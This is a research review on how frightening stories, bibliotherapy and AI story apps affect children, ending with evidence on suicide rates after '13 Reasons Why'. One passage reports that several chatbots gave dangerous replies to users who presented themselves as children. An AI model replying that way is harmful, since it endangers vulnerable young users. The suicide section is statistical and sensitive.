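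Most eleven-year-olds don't need a story to explain that death is permanent. They may be more interested in details that adults find awkward. Schonfeld and Kappelman describe fourth graders who kept asking why a dead person's eyes stay closed. Once they had the answer, they said little more than "Oh, gross" and moved on. A story for an eleven-year-old about a dog's death could let two characters disagree about whether the dog still exists somewhere, or have a family decide to end the dog's life and wonder afterwards whether they waited too long. This research doesn't suggest that the story has to end with the family getting a new puppy.

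## Does frightening fiction help or harm children?

Scary films and programmes affect most children only slightly, but a few react badly, and children under ten are more easily affected. Most children also enjoy being frightened sometimes. This may make them more resilient, but that is much less certain. Researchers have studied written stories far less than films.

### What frightens children at different ages

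Joanne Cantor, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin, began studying how the media frighten children in 1980. Her account starts from Piaget's stages of thinking, which Education Week (1996) summarises. Between about 3 and 7, children react mainly to how things look and struggle to understand how one thing can turn into another. From 7 to 11, they learn that appearances can mislead, but they don't fully grasp abstract ideas until early adolescence. If fear follows the same course, preschoolers should be most afraid of things that look frightening, eight-year-olds should be most afraid of things that could really happen, and teenagers should also fear more abstract threats.

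Glenn Sparks and Cantor tested this with *The Incredible Hulk*, a television series about a mild-mannered scientist who turns into a huge green creature and rescues people. Preschool children were most afraid after the transformation. Older primary-school children were much less afraid then, because they understood that the creature was still the hero and had come to help. In Purdue University's *Big-screen fear coming too soon for kids* (2003), Sparks explains that children under six may not realise that the Hulk keeps his good intentions when he changes shape.

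Cantor and her colleagues found the opposite age pattern for *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Parents reported that it upset teenagers much more than it upset children under 12. Much of the film's horror depends on knowing what a nuclear war would mean.

Between kindergarten and about age 12, imaginary creatures become less common in children's drawings of their fears and realistic injuries become more common, according to *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films.

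These ages are approximate. Piaget put children's understanding of death several years too late, and his stages may underestimate young children here too. But the order matters for a story app. A violence filter might pass a picture of a kind old woman with a hideous face, which could terrify a four-year-old, and block a cartoon sword fight that wouldn't worry a nine-year-old. In Beliefnet's *Media Violence and Children's Fears* (2000), Cantor notes that parents also often find it hard to predict what will frighten their children.

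### Frights that last

Cantor's *Children's Fright Responses to Television and Films* reports a random telephone survey of parents in Madison, Wisconsin, in which 43% said that a programme or film had frightened their child for longer than the viewing, which could mean one night or several months.

Some frights last into adulthood. The University of Michigan's *Scary movies, TV have lasting effects on youth* describes a 1999 study in which Kristen Harrison and Cantor questioned more than 150 students at two American universities. About 26% still felt some anxiety because of a film or programme that had frightened them in childhood or adolescence, and 90% remembered having seen one.

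Adults' memories are a weak guide to how often this happens. People remember their worst frights and forget most of the films that didn't bother them. They may also blame a film for a fear they already had. Even if every memory is accurate, the 90% covers a whole childhood of viewing, and small risks add up, as they do when a filter checks a fairy tale excerpt by excerpt. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 films and programmes carried a 1.2% risk of a memorable fright. The chance of at least one would be about 91%, so Harrison and Cantor's result is compatible with a risk of just over 1% per film or programme. The 26% is harder to dismiss because it concerns how these students felt when they answered.

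The most severe cases come from psychiatrists' reports. *Fear and the Media*, an encyclopedia entry, describes patients who had disabling anxiety for days or weeks after films such as *The Exorcist*, some of whom needed hospital treatment. Most had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis but were under other kinds of stress. These reports show that extreme reactions can occur, but they don't establish how rare such reactions are.

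The best evidence on the average effect is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. *The impact of “scary” TV and film on children's internalizing emotions* (Pearce and Field, 2016) examined fear, anxiety, sadness and sleep problems, and found an overall correlation of 0.18 with scary television and film. If half of all children watched scary programmes and half had above-average distress, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that 59% of the viewers had above-average distress, compared with 41% of the others. This difference is small, but parents might still care about it.

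The association did not differ significantly between factual and fictional material, or between material with and without violence. In *Scary TV's impact on kids is overstated, say psychologists* (Hakner, 2015), Andy Field concludes that most children "are not affected very much at all" but that a small minority react severely. He suspects that anxious or introverted children may be less resilient. He also points out that television guidelines focus on violence, although a programme can be frightening without it.

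An average can hide these severe reactions. If 3 out of 100 children had nightmares for weeks after watching a film and the other 97 were unaffected, the film's average effect would be small even though its effect on those three was severe.

### Learning to fear a quokka

Field and other psychologists have also tested whether words alone can make a child afraid. They use animals that British children have probably never heard of, such as the quoll and the quokka, two Australian marsupials, so the children start with no opinion of them. In *The effects of verbal information and approach-avoidance training on children's fear-related responses* (2015), children listened through headphones to two versions of a story, matched in length and content. One made an animal sound threatening, and the other made a second animal sound pleasant. The researchers randomly assigned the animals to the versions.

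Researchers then measure the children's beliefs. The questionnaire in *Preventing the Development of Observationally Learnt Fears in Children* includes the question "Would you be scared if you saw a quokka?", which children answer on a scale from 0 ("No, not at all") to 4 ("Yes, definitely").

*The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children's Fear Acquisition* (2024) combined the results of studies in which parents gave their children threatening information. In the experiments, this information raised children's fear and avoidance by an average of 1.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.75). If scores are normally distributed, the average child who heard the threat would be more fearful than about 90% of children who didn't. Neither the child's age nor existing anxiety made a significant difference to the effect.

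These experiments are closer to written stories than horror films are, because the fear comes from words. But the researchers present the threat as a fact about an animal the child knows nothing about. A child who has met several friendly dogs has good evidence against a story about a vicious one, and a nine-year-old knows that dragons don't exist. The greater risk may come from stories that contain false claims about real things. A seven-year-old who reads in a story that house spiders bite sleeping children may believe it long after forgetting the plot.

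Children also learn from other people's fear. In *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, children became more afraid of unfamiliar animals shown with frightened faces and less afraid of those shown with happy ones. Giving the children information beforehand did not prevent them from learning the fear, but seeing people react positively to the animal helped. How a story's characters respond to danger may therefore matter as much as the danger. In its advice for parents, *Dealing with fear and media*, the Canadian media-literacy organisation MediaSmarts recommends heroes who visibly manage their own fear.

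### Do children enjoy being frightened?

Psychologists call fear that a person seeks out and enjoys "recreational fear". It starts early. The Danish horror researcher Mathias Clasen (AngloFiles, 2023) describes peek-a-boo as a jump scare for babies, and mildly scary stories such as "The Three Billy Goats Gruff" as a later step.

*The psychology of scary fun* (Petrova, 2025) describes the largest recent survey, in which Mihaela Taranu, Clasen and colleagues questioned 1,600 parents in Denmark, each about one child aged 1 to 17. The parents first had to pass a short exercise on telling activities that are both scary and enjoyable from those that are only one or the other. They reported that 93% of the children enjoyed at least one activity that was both, and that 70% took part in one every week. The most popular category was activities involving speed, heights or depths, such as slides and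 fairground rides, followed by scary media, including stories.

Younger children mostly preferred chasing, hiding and pretend play, usually with their family. Enjoyment of scary films and games rose steadily with age, and friends gradually replaced parents as companions. The survey depended on what parents noticed, and parents of children aged about 11 and over more often said they didn't know where or with whom their child did these things. Danish families may also be more relaxed about scary play than families elsewhere.

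Enjoying scary programmes doesn't stop children from having nightmares. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* describes an early study in which about 40% of 43 children aged 7 and 8 liked scary programmes, 68% said they avoided them and 24% reported nightmares. These figures add up to more than 100% because some children gave more than one answer. Among 46 children aged 11 and 12, 65% liked scary programmes and 13% reported nightmares.

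The amount of fear also matters. For *Playing With Fear* (2020), Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues fitted 110 visitors to a haunted house with heart-rate monitors, filmed them at the scariest points and asked how frightened they were and how much they enjoyed it. Enjoyment followed an inverted U: it rose with fear up to a point and then fell. A simple equation for such a curve is:

enjoyment = *a* + *b* × fear − *c* × fear²

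When *b* and *c* are positive, enjoyment is highest where fear equals *b* ÷ 2*c*. It is lower when a story has so little fear that it is dull, or so much that it is unpleasant.

The visitors were aged 12 to 57 and had chosen to enter a haunted house, so the study can't show where enjoyment peaks for a five-year-old. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear*, the line between fun and unpleasantness varies even among people like these. The Psychologist also describes an earlier experiment in which some visitors tried to increase their fear and others tried to reduce it. The first group felt much more afraid, but both groups were equally satisfied. People may enjoy fear partly because they can adjust it.

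Neither result shows that scary entertainment builds resilience, and children enjoy many things that don't benefit them. In The Saturday Evening Post's *The Science of a Good Scare* (2023), Clasen reports that people who watched many horror films showed greater psychological resilience during the first COVID-19 lockdown. He presumes that the films had trained them to regulate their fear. But the study did not assign anyone to watch horror, so calmer people may have been more willing to watch it.

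### Does risky play protect against anxiety?

The argument that fear can be good for children comes mainly from research on physical play. Sandseter and Kennair (2011), in *Children's Risky Play from an Evolutionary Perspective*, propose that thrilling play works against phobias. Young children naturally fear heights, for example, which protects them while they are too clumsy to climb safely. As they grow more capable, the thrill of climbing draws them to heights, and the fear fades. Therapists treat phobias in a similar way, by exposing patients to what they fear.

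Dodd and Lester (2021), in *Adventurous Play as a Mechanism for Reducing Risk for Childhood Anxiety*, extend this idea to anxiety in general. A child climbing a tree feels her heart race, doesn't know whether she will reach the next branch and has to manage both. After many climbs, she may learn that a racing heart isn't dangerous, that she can bear uncertainty and that she usually copes. Dodd and Lester present this as a hypothesis and expect only a small effect on the risk of anxiety.

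The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. Dodd and Lester cite a long-term study in which children who had injured themselves in falls were less likely to fear heights at 18. This contradicts the idea that a painful fall causes lasting fear, but fearless children may climb more and so fall more often. Dodd, Nesbit and FitzGibbon (2022), in *Child’s Play*, found that children who spent more time playing adventurously had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. The correlation was −0.19 among 427 families in Northern Ireland and −0.06 among 1,919 in Great Britain. In the larger and more representative sample, adventurous play therefore accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in symptoms (0.06² = 0.0036). In both samples, parents reported the play as well as the symptoms.

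*Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, only five of which reported on randomised trials. General risky play tended to go with better mental health, but rough-and-tumble play had mostly negative associations. The effects were consistently small, and the reviewers judged the evidence too weak for firm conclusions.

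Applying the theory to stories requires another step. In Aarhus University's *Risky play as a recreational fear activity*, Dodd suggests that the theory might extend to other kinds of recreational fear, but she says a key unknown is what happens to children who miss these experiences. A boy who hears about a dragon has to manage his own fear while he listens, but he learns at most that somebody else coped, whereas the girl in the tree learns that she can cope because she does something difficult herself.

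### Readers of challenged books

Researchers have studied the effects of television and video games much more than those of books. One reason, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, is that people read a book over a longer time, which makes its effects harder to measure.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, made one of the few attempts to measure how contested books affect young readers. Stetson University's *“Banned” books study has surprising results* (2014) reports that he asked 282 students aged 12 to 18 whether they had read any of 30 books that people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries. Reading these books did not predict crime or school grades, but it was associated with more civic involvement and, in a small subgroup of readers, more mental-health symptoms. According to ArtsHub's *Banned books, good boys and sad girls*, the link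 with neurotic symptoms held only for girls.

The study was cross-sectional, meaning Ferguson measured reading and behaviour at the same time. The books might have distressed some girls, or already distressed girls might have looked for books about people like themselves. Ferguson left both possibilities open. The lack of a link with crime is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because 282 students from South Texas, nearly all Hispanic, can't represent teenagers everywhere.

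Not all the challenged books were frightening, either. The list included *The Hunger Games*, in which children kill each other, but also *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick. The results cast doubt on the fear that reading challenged books turns teenagers into criminals, but they can't show how a particular scary scene affects a seven-year-old.

### What changes the outcome?

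Several features of the child, the story and the setting could explain why the same scene delights one child and keeps another awake, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Feature | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Children under 10 react more strongly | Pearce and Field's meta-analysis |
| Temperament | Wary children may be more easily upset | Field's suggestion about introverted children |
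| Existing anxiety | Anxious children may find it harder to cope | Field's suggestion; no difference in the experiments on parents' warnings |
| Realism | Believable threats may frighten older children more | Mixed |
| Sound and image | A frightening appearance matters most to young children | The *Hulk* research |
| Control over stopping | The child can keep fear at an enjoyable level | Inference from haunted-house visitors, many of them probably adults |
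| An adult present | The child has somebody to offer comfort or explain | Research on coping; not a direct test with stories |
| A resolved ending | The child finds out that the danger can pass | Mostly inference |

Studies conflict on whether frightening content affects children more when it is factual than when it is fictional. Pearce and Field found no significant difference, but in *Children's Direct Fright and Worry Reactions to Violence in Fiction and News*, children reported more fear when researchers described violence as news than as fiction. A label such as "only a story" can help only children who understand it. According to MediaSmarts' *Dealing With Fear Media*, children begin to develop that understanding at about ages 6 to 8.

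Temperament makes it hard to decide how strict a rule should be. Some children are wary of anything unfamiliar, and Dodd and Lester describe them as at higher risk of later anxiety disorders, particularly when their mothers support avoidance. The children most likely to be upset by a scary story may therefore benefit least from never hearing one. This is no reason to frighten them on purpose. A therapist exposes a child to a fear gradually and watches how the child responds, whereas an app may tell a bedtime story about a wolf without knowing that the child is anxious. An adult who knows the child could start with a less frightening story.

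A resolved ending seems a sensible precaution for young children, but softening a story by removing the danger leaves nothing to resolve. When the wolf appears and the pigs defeat him, the child sees both the danger and a way out of it.

### Comforting a frightened child

Reassurance has to suit the child's age. Young children usually need physical comfort or distraction, such as a hug, a favourite blanket or a drink, or need the film to stop. Telling a four-year-old that the monster isn't real works much less well, because she still has to reason about something that looks real to her.

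Verbal reassurance can backfire with young children. In one experiment, Barbara Wilson and Cantor told children that most snakes are not poisonous before showing them a film scene full of snakes. This tended to reduce older children's fear, but it made kindergarteners and first graders more afraid, apparently because they noticed "poisonous" more than "not". A visual demonstration can work better for this age group. In another of Cantor's experiments, children were less afraid of the Hulk after watching a make-up artist gradually turn the actor into him.

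Explanations become more useful from about age eight, when children can remind themselves that actors are pretending or that a shark can't get into a swimming pool. For realistic threats, an adult can explain how unlikely they are and what the family would do, though even many adults find probability difficult. University of Michigan's *Long-term fright reactions extend beyond scary movies, TV shows* (2016) describes a follow-up to the 1999 study, in which people frightened after the age of 13 more often used such reasoning, while younger children relied on avoidance and physical comfort.

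A story app can explain things to an older child but can't comfort a younger one with a hug. A cheerful note at the end of a story for four-year-olds that monsters aren't real would probably reassure the parent more than the child.

### From the screen to the page

Most of the evidence on harm concerns film and television, so the correlation of 0.18 can't serve as an estimate for written stories. Text has no sudden noises or hideous faces, which the *Hulk* research suggests should frighten the youngest children most. A plain-text story about an ogre should therefore frighten a four-year-old less than a film about one. An illustration could remove much of that advantage, which is a reason to check pictures for young children more strictly than words.

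The advantage is probably smaller for older children, whose fears depend more on what they understand. The quokka experiments show that a spoken description can frighten a child. Pearce (2023), in *Children's true and false memories of valenced material*, found that children remembered negative narratives better than positive ones. A child may therefore not quickly forget a story that bothered him, although better memory isn't the same as distress.

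Education Week reports that Cantor contrasts television with reading aloud, where a parent can also change the ending. A nine-year-old who reads alone can close the book, but her parents may not notice if she lies awake afterwards.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could randomly give children of the same age the original or a softened version of one mildly scary story, with or without pictures, and ask parents about their children's sleep and worries over the following week. Without such a test, the research on screen media supports care with grotesque images for preschoolers and with believable threats for older children. It doesn't support banning every frightening scene in stories for ages 2 to 12, or show that children who never encounter frightening stories will be worse off.

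## Does reading about a problem help a child who has it?

Reading about a problem probably helps some children, especially when an adult works through the book with them. The best evidence is for workbooks that teach children or their parents to handle anxiety and depression. Researchers have tested fiction much less, and usually together with discussion or games, so it is hard to tell what the story itself contributed.

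### Workbooks, fiction and informal reading

Bibliotherapy is the planned use of reading to help with an emotional or behavioural problem. There is no agreed definition beyond that. *The impact of school-based creative bibliotherapy interventions* (Redman, Melendez-Torres and colleagues, 2024) describes two main types. Self-help bibliotherapy uses non-fiction, often workbooks based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Creative bibliotherapy uses fiction and poetry.

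Parents and teachers do something similar without giving it a name. Western News' *What if a storybook could help parents manage their child’s anxiety?* (2025) suggests picture books about worry, with questions for parents to ask. In one of them, Julia Cook's *Wilma Jean the Worry Machine*, a teacher shows a girl how to tell worries she can control from those she can't, a lesson that could come from a workbook. A parent who asks an AI system for a story about a dead dog is also using a story informally, usually without questions to go with it.

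### How reading is supposed to help

The traditional account goes back to the American scholar Caroline Shrodes, who described three steps in about 1950: identification, catharsis and insight. Later writers often add a fourth, the discovery that other people share the problem. For a seven-year-old whose dog has died, the steps might go like this:

- Identification: she recognises herself in a girl whose dog has died.
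- Catharsis: she cries over the girl's dog and feels some relief.
- Insight: the girl learns that shouting at her dog didn't make him ill, and the child realises that the same is true of her own dog.
- Shared experience: she finds out that other children lose dogs too.

If the dog recovers, the process stops at the first step, because the girl in the story no longer has the child's problem.

All of this is plausible, but researchers have rarely tested any of the steps separately. Redman and colleagues point out that the theories mostly describe a person reading alone, while most studies have tested groups that read and talk together.

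Identification depends on similarity between reader and character, but nobody knows how much similarity helps, or whether it always does. *Literary reading and eating disorders* reports survey evidence of harm as well as help. Redman and colleagues describe research by Sarah McNicol, which found that readers disliked stories in which a sick person simply recovers or everything stays chaotic, and preferred stories about people who learn to live with an illness. This counts slightly against a story in which the dog gets better, but the research was on stories about human illness and can't show what a grieving seven-year-old needs.

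The evidence for catharsis is weak, and a related experiment gives some reason to doubt it. In 2002, the psychologist Brad Bushman found that students who hit a punching bag while thinking about somebody who had annoyed them ended up angrier than students who sat quietly. Crying over a story is gentler, so it may work differently.

Insight resembles reappraisal, a CBT technique for finding another way to understand an upsetting event. Insight is also the step with the most direct evidence, from a trial of school reading described below. The value of shared experience is harder to establish, because a reading group also provides company, a skilled leader and a reason to turn up each week.

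### What the trials add up to

Montgomery and Maunders (2015), in *The effectiveness of creative bibliotherapy*, looked only for randomised trials of fiction and poetry with children aged 5 to 16. They found 9,180 records and ended up with eight trials. These differed too much to combine into one average, so the review gives a range of effects, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Range of effects |
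|---|---|
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.48 to 1.28 |
| Aggression and similar problems | 0.53 to 1.09 |
| Helpful behaviour and attitudes to others | 0 to 1.2 |

Montgomery and Maunders call these effects small to moderate. By the usual convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large, so their description is cautious for the upper figures. That caution seems right, because eight varied trials can't show which kinds of story help or which children benefit. All of the trials also included something like the steps of CBT, which a therapist could have taught without a story.

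*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of bibliotherapy for depression and anxiety disorders* (2018), a meta-analysis with a wider definition of bibliotherapy, combined eight randomised trials with 979 participants aged 18 or under. On average, symptoms fell by 0.52 standard deviations more with bibliotherapy than in control conditions (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.89). If scores are normally distributed, the average treated child ended up better off than about 70% of the control group, with a plausible range of 56% to 81%. The benefit was clearer for depressed adolescents than for anxious children. With so few trials, unpublished trials that found no benefit could also have inflated the average.

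The 0.52 is weak evidence that stories help, including a company's bedtime stories. The meta-analysis counted any treatment that used written materials, and most research on bibliotherapy concerns self-help books, so fiction probably made up little of the evidence, if any.

Workbooks seem to work much better with help from an adult. *Assessment and management of anxiety disorders in children and adolescents* describes an Australian trial in which 26% of anxious children aged 6 to 12 recovered after their parents received a workbook, compared with 7% of untreated children. In another Australian trial, parents had a workbook and nine weekly phone calls or emails from a therapist, and almost 90% of the children no longer met the criteria for their main anxiety disorder. The two trials had different participants, so the therapist may not account for the whole difference. But ACAMH's *Help yourself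 (but get some support)*, a summary of a 2019 meta-analysis, concludes that self-help with guidance works for common mental health disorders in young people.

More recent reviews have not changed this picture much. In 2026, Redman's team completed a review of 23 studies of creative bibliotherapy in schools, covering children aged 5 to 16. Li and Xie (2026), in *Effects of a cognitive-poetics-based narrative intervention*, summarise its results as encouraging but uneven, with a substantial risk of bias in many of the studies. The programmes that helped children tended to have suitable texts, structured discussion and trained leaders. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent developments in bibliotherapy for adolescent depression*, are more optimistic and conclude that both fiction and self-help can reduce teenagers' symptoms. However, theirs is a narrative review, which allows more freedom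 in choosing and weighing studies.

### A storybook about the dark

*Uncle Lightfoot, Flip That Switch* is a storybook for young children who are afraid of the dark. Its chapters introduce games that gradually get the child used to darkness. *Efficacy of bibliotherapy combined with games to reduce fear of the dark* (Orgilés, Belzunegui-Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested a Spanish version with 22 chapters and 18 games on 39 children aged 4 to 8.

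The parents of 23 children read the book and played the games with them at home for four or five weeks. They also used rewards and relaxation exercises, and the researchers phoned them every week. The other 16 families waited and received the materials afterwards. Parents filled in questionnaires before and after, with these average scores:

| Parents' ratings | Book and games | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
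| Fear of the night and distressing experiences | 24.2, then 15.5 | 21.1, then 19.2 |
| Fear of imaginary things, such as ghosts | 10.3, then 5.6 | 8.9, then 8.5 |
| Fear of losing or being separated from family | 12.9, then 9.6 | 10.9, then 10.4 |
| Ability to manage in the dark (out of 22) | 6.1, then 16.0 | 7.3, then 8.1 |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant for every measure here except fear of separation. The largest change was in what the children could do, such as staying alone in a dark room.

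But the researchers assigned families by where they lived, for convenience. Of the 23 families who used the book, 21 came from the province of Alicante, and none of the waiting families did. The parents also knew which group they were in, and those who had spent a month on the programme had reason to notice improvement. Their nightly records showed less dramatic changes than the questionnaires. Children fell asleep in about 11 minutes instead of 23. The number who needed company to fall asleep dropped from 17 at the start to 11 near the end, but that change was not statistically significant.

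Even if the whole improvement was real, much of it may have come from the games. Orgilés and colleagues attribute the better sleep to skills that the children practised in them. The game parents most often named as the most helpful was one in which a blindfolded child finds another person. *Reducing the Nighttime Fears of Young Children Through a Brief Parent-Delivered Treatment*, a Hungarian trial of the same book, had 73 children and also grouped them by where they lived. Separation anxiety and problem behaviour at night fell more in children who spent more time on the exposure and relaxation games. That fits the idea that practice matters, although families who were already doing well may have played more.

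To isolate the story, researchers would need a group that played the games without it:

story's effect = improvement with story and games − improvement with games alone

They would also need a group in which parents read an unrelated book for the same amount of time, to measure the effect of the extra attention. Neither trial had these groups. Even if the story doesn't reduce fear directly, it may still be useful because it gives a four-year-old a reason to play in a dark room, which an app that kept its characters out of the dark couldn't do.

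### The same novels with different questions

Li and Xie's trial came closer to separating reading from discussion. They randomly split 180 children, aged 10 to 12, into two groups that each had three 40-minute sessions a week for 12 weeks. Both groups read excerpts, in Chinese translation, from *Wonder*, *The Boy at the Back of the Class*, *Matilda* and *Holes*. One group did ordinary reading comprehension, with vocabulary and plot summaries. The other considered how an event looked to different characters and how else a character could understand a setback. The children didn't have to talk about their own lives.

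Anxiety and depression scores fell from 31.4 to 23.8 in the second group and from 31.8 to 28.7 in the comprehension group. The groups differed by 0.82 standard deviations at the end and by 0.60 four weeks later. Li and Xie also measured how absorbed the children were in the stories and how often they used reappraisal. In their statistical model, absorption and reappraisal accounted for a little under half of the effect on psychological difficulties. Li and Xie didn't randomise either process, so something else, such as livelier conversation, could have produced the same pattern.

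The effect is large for a classroom programme, which is a reason to wait for a replication. Only four instructors taught the sessions, two for each group, and both the instructors and the children knew which group they were in. The researchers didn't account for how children taught together may change in similar ways, and they didn't register their main outcomes in advance.

Both groups read the same kind of material, so the trial tests the effect of the questions, not the novels. The comprehension group also improved, but the trial had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the novels helped. The children weren't psychiatric patients, and many may not have had the problems they were reading about. The panel that chose the books rejected 4 of 18 novels because it judged some of the content unnecessarily mature or distressing. It kept *Matilda*, which has a cruel headmistress,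 and *Holes*, in which boys do forced labour in a desert camp.

### Grief, illness and separation

Claims that stories help children through serious trouble often go further than the evidence. *Healing With Books*, a literature review, states that bibliotherapy can help children and young people heal after trauma. Glavin and Montgomery, in *Creative bibliotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, searched for sound studies of fiction and poetry as a treatment for PTSD and found none that met their criteria. The 13 studies they excluded had useful information about whether people liked the approach, but were too weakly designed to show whether it worked.

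One of the best trials on grief used books as the comparison. Irwin Sandler and colleagues at Arizona State University (2003) randomly assigned 156 bereaved families, with 244 children aged 8 to 16, to a group programme or to books about grief that they read at home. The programme improved parenting and coping more than the books did. Eleven months later, it had also reduced emotional and behavioural problems among girls and among children who had more problems at the start. Sharlene Wolchik and colleagues (2000) compared programmes for divorced mothers and their children with books about divorce, and the programmes again did better on several measures. Neither trial had a group that received nothing, so the books may have helped a little or not at all.

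One experiment suggests that a story can help a child without being about the child's problem. Guilherme Brockington and colleagues (2021) had storytellers visit 81 children in intensive care in Brazil, telling some of them light, cheerful stories and asking the others riddles. Pain and cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, fell more after the stories. Both groups had a friendly visitor, so attention alone can't explain the difference. But each child had only one session, so the study doesn't show lasting relief.

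### Bettelheim's case for fairy tales

The best-known argument that frightening stories help children is *The Uses of Enchantment* (1976), by Bruno Bettelheim, the psychologist who had criticised *Where the Wild Things Are*. He believed that young children have feelings they can't explain or admit, such as rage at a parent or jealousy of a sister, and that fairy tales let them direct these feelings at a character instead. A girl who is furious with her mother can hate Snow White's stepmother without guilt, and keep the idea of a good mother who died. When the heroine survives, he argued, the child gains confidence that she can get through her own troubles.

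Softening a tale would therefore take away what the child needs from it. Bettelheim complained that modern "safe" stories leave out death and ageing, and he defended the punishment of villains because it reassures children that evil loses. But he insisted on a happy ending and preferred fairy tales to realistic stories. His argument supports keeping harsh punishments in fairy tales, such as the queen's red-hot iron shoes in "Snow White", much better than it supports a realistic story with a sad ending, such as one that ends at a dog's grave.

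Bettelheim offered interpretations and anecdotes, but never compared children who heard the original tales with children who heard softened ones. His Freudian theory is also very hard to test, because it can explain why a child loves "Hansel and Gretel" (the tale has met an unconscious need) or hates it (the tale may have touched a conflict she isn't ready to face).

Bettelheim also treated Snow White's stepmother as part of the story's psychological wisdom, but Wilhelm Grimm introduced her when he revised the tale. In 1984, the historian Robert Darnton objected that psychoanalysts treated tales with a long history of revision as if they were timeless. A defender could reply that the version with the stepmother lasted because it suited children better. In 1991, the folklorist Alan Dundes accused Bettelheim of borrowing heavily from an earlier book, Julius Heuscher's *A Psychiatric Study of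 Fairy Tales*, without proper credit.

After Bettelheim died in 1990, former residents of the Chicago school he had run for disturbed children said that he had hit and humiliated them, while others defended him. Richard Pollak concluded in his 1997 biography that Bettelheim had also exaggerated his training in Vienna. None of this refutes his argument about fairy tales, but it is now hard to justify trusting his account of the children he had known, as his readers had to.

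It is still a reasonable hypothesis that a child may find a feeling easier to think about when it belongs to a character. Glavin and Montgomery similarly suggest, without the Freudian theory, that fiction might let people approach a threat safely, much as exposure therapy does. Li and Xie's results are also compatible with the hypothesis, since the children discussed the characters' setbacks and not their own. Bettelheim advised adults not to explain a tale's meaning to a child, whereas successful school programmes usually include structured discussion. But asking a child what she thinks of the stepmother is different from telling her what the stepmother stands for, so the two approaches may be less opposed than they seem.

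### Stories and conversations made by AI

Generative AI could make it much easier to match a story to a child. A parent could ask for a story about a girl of the same age as their daughter, with the same breed of dog and the same worry about having shouted at him. This would apply the theory of identification more closely than any library can. But nobody knows how much similarity helps, so a closely matched story isn't necessarily better, and for some children it may be too close.

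Much of the benefit in the trials seems to come from what people do around the reading, and AI systems can now take part in that. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children*, built StoryMate, a tablet app that reads existing books aloud and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to chat with the child about them. The app picks out a concept in the story, explains it and connects it to the real world. The 12 children, 14 parents and 13 education experts in the study valued the personal features but wanted more control over what the chatbot discussed and how it guided the child.

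The study examined people's opinions of the app and did not measure anxiety or grief. StoryMate's conversations are also closer to the comprehension lessons in Li and Xie's trial than to the sessions that reduced distress. In interviews before Chen and colleagues built the app, some parents wanted a story about a snake to lead to facts about whether snakes are poisonous, while others wanted their children to decide what to take from a story. The second approach is probably more useful for a bereaved child, who would get little help from a chatbot that responded to a story about a dead dog with facts about how long dogs live.

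Therapeutic stories can also give bad advice. *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, a 2025 review of treatments that may prolong young people's anxiety, found no studies of harm from unvetted self-help books for anxious children, but it notes that an ineffective treatment can prolong a child's anxiety. An AI story could do the same even if it contains nothing frightening. For example, the parents of a boy who is afraid of the dark might leave every light on and let him sleep in their bed from then on. A safety filter would pass this story, and many parents would like it. *Uncle Lightfoot*, by contrast, treats the same fear by having the child play in a dark room.

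## Where does the evidence support strict rules?

The evidence for strict rules is strongest for stories that show how someone died by suicide and for chatbots that keep a child in a long, private conversation. Some young people may copy a suicide they have seen on screen, and several chatbots have given dangerous replies to users who presented themselves as children. Both findings are relevant to fiction, but neither gives much reason to keep a pet's death or a frightening animal out of a story.

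### Suicides after *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released the first season of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. Its main character, 17-year-old Hannah Baker, kills herself and leaves tapes for the people she blames. The series showed her death in detail, and critics objected that it also made asking for help look pointless. Netflix cut the scene in 2019.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, estimated how many suicides to expect each month from the long-term trend and the time of year. They then compared this with what happened:

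rate ratio = observed rate ÷ expected rate

In April 2017, the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was 29% higher than expected (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.53). The researchers estimated 195 extra suicides in this age group from April to December. They found no similar increase in adult suicides or in homicides. The age group contained about 33 million people, so 195 deaths would be about six per million. No experiment could detect a risk this small, but a company with millions of young users can't dismiss it.

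However, the pattern doesn't fit copying very well. Bridge and colleagues expected a larger effect on girls, who resemble Hannah more closely, but the rise was significant only in boys. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, found that boys' suicides had risen just as much in March, before the series came out, and found no effect on boys in the following months. Suicide among young men had been increasing for years and rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which is more than one television series is likely to explain.

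Bridge's team replied that Netflix had begun promoting the series in March. Romer then pointed out in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that searches for suicide-related topics didn't noticeably increase until April. He later analysed weekly deaths and attributed the rise among boys to the time of year.

A separate analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues is more consistent with copying in one respect, because the percentage increase in suicides was larger among girls and young women. They estimated 37 extra suicides among girls and young women aged 10 to 19 (a 22% increase) and 66 among boys and young men (12%) between April and June 2017. But the sharpest increase was in suicides by a method the series had not shown.

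*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found 12 studies. Six counted suicides, but only two of those were sound enough for the main analysis. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, and their combined results showed an 18% increase in suicides (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). The review also found signs that studies with no effect had gone unpublished. None of the studies could establish whether the people who died had watched the programme.

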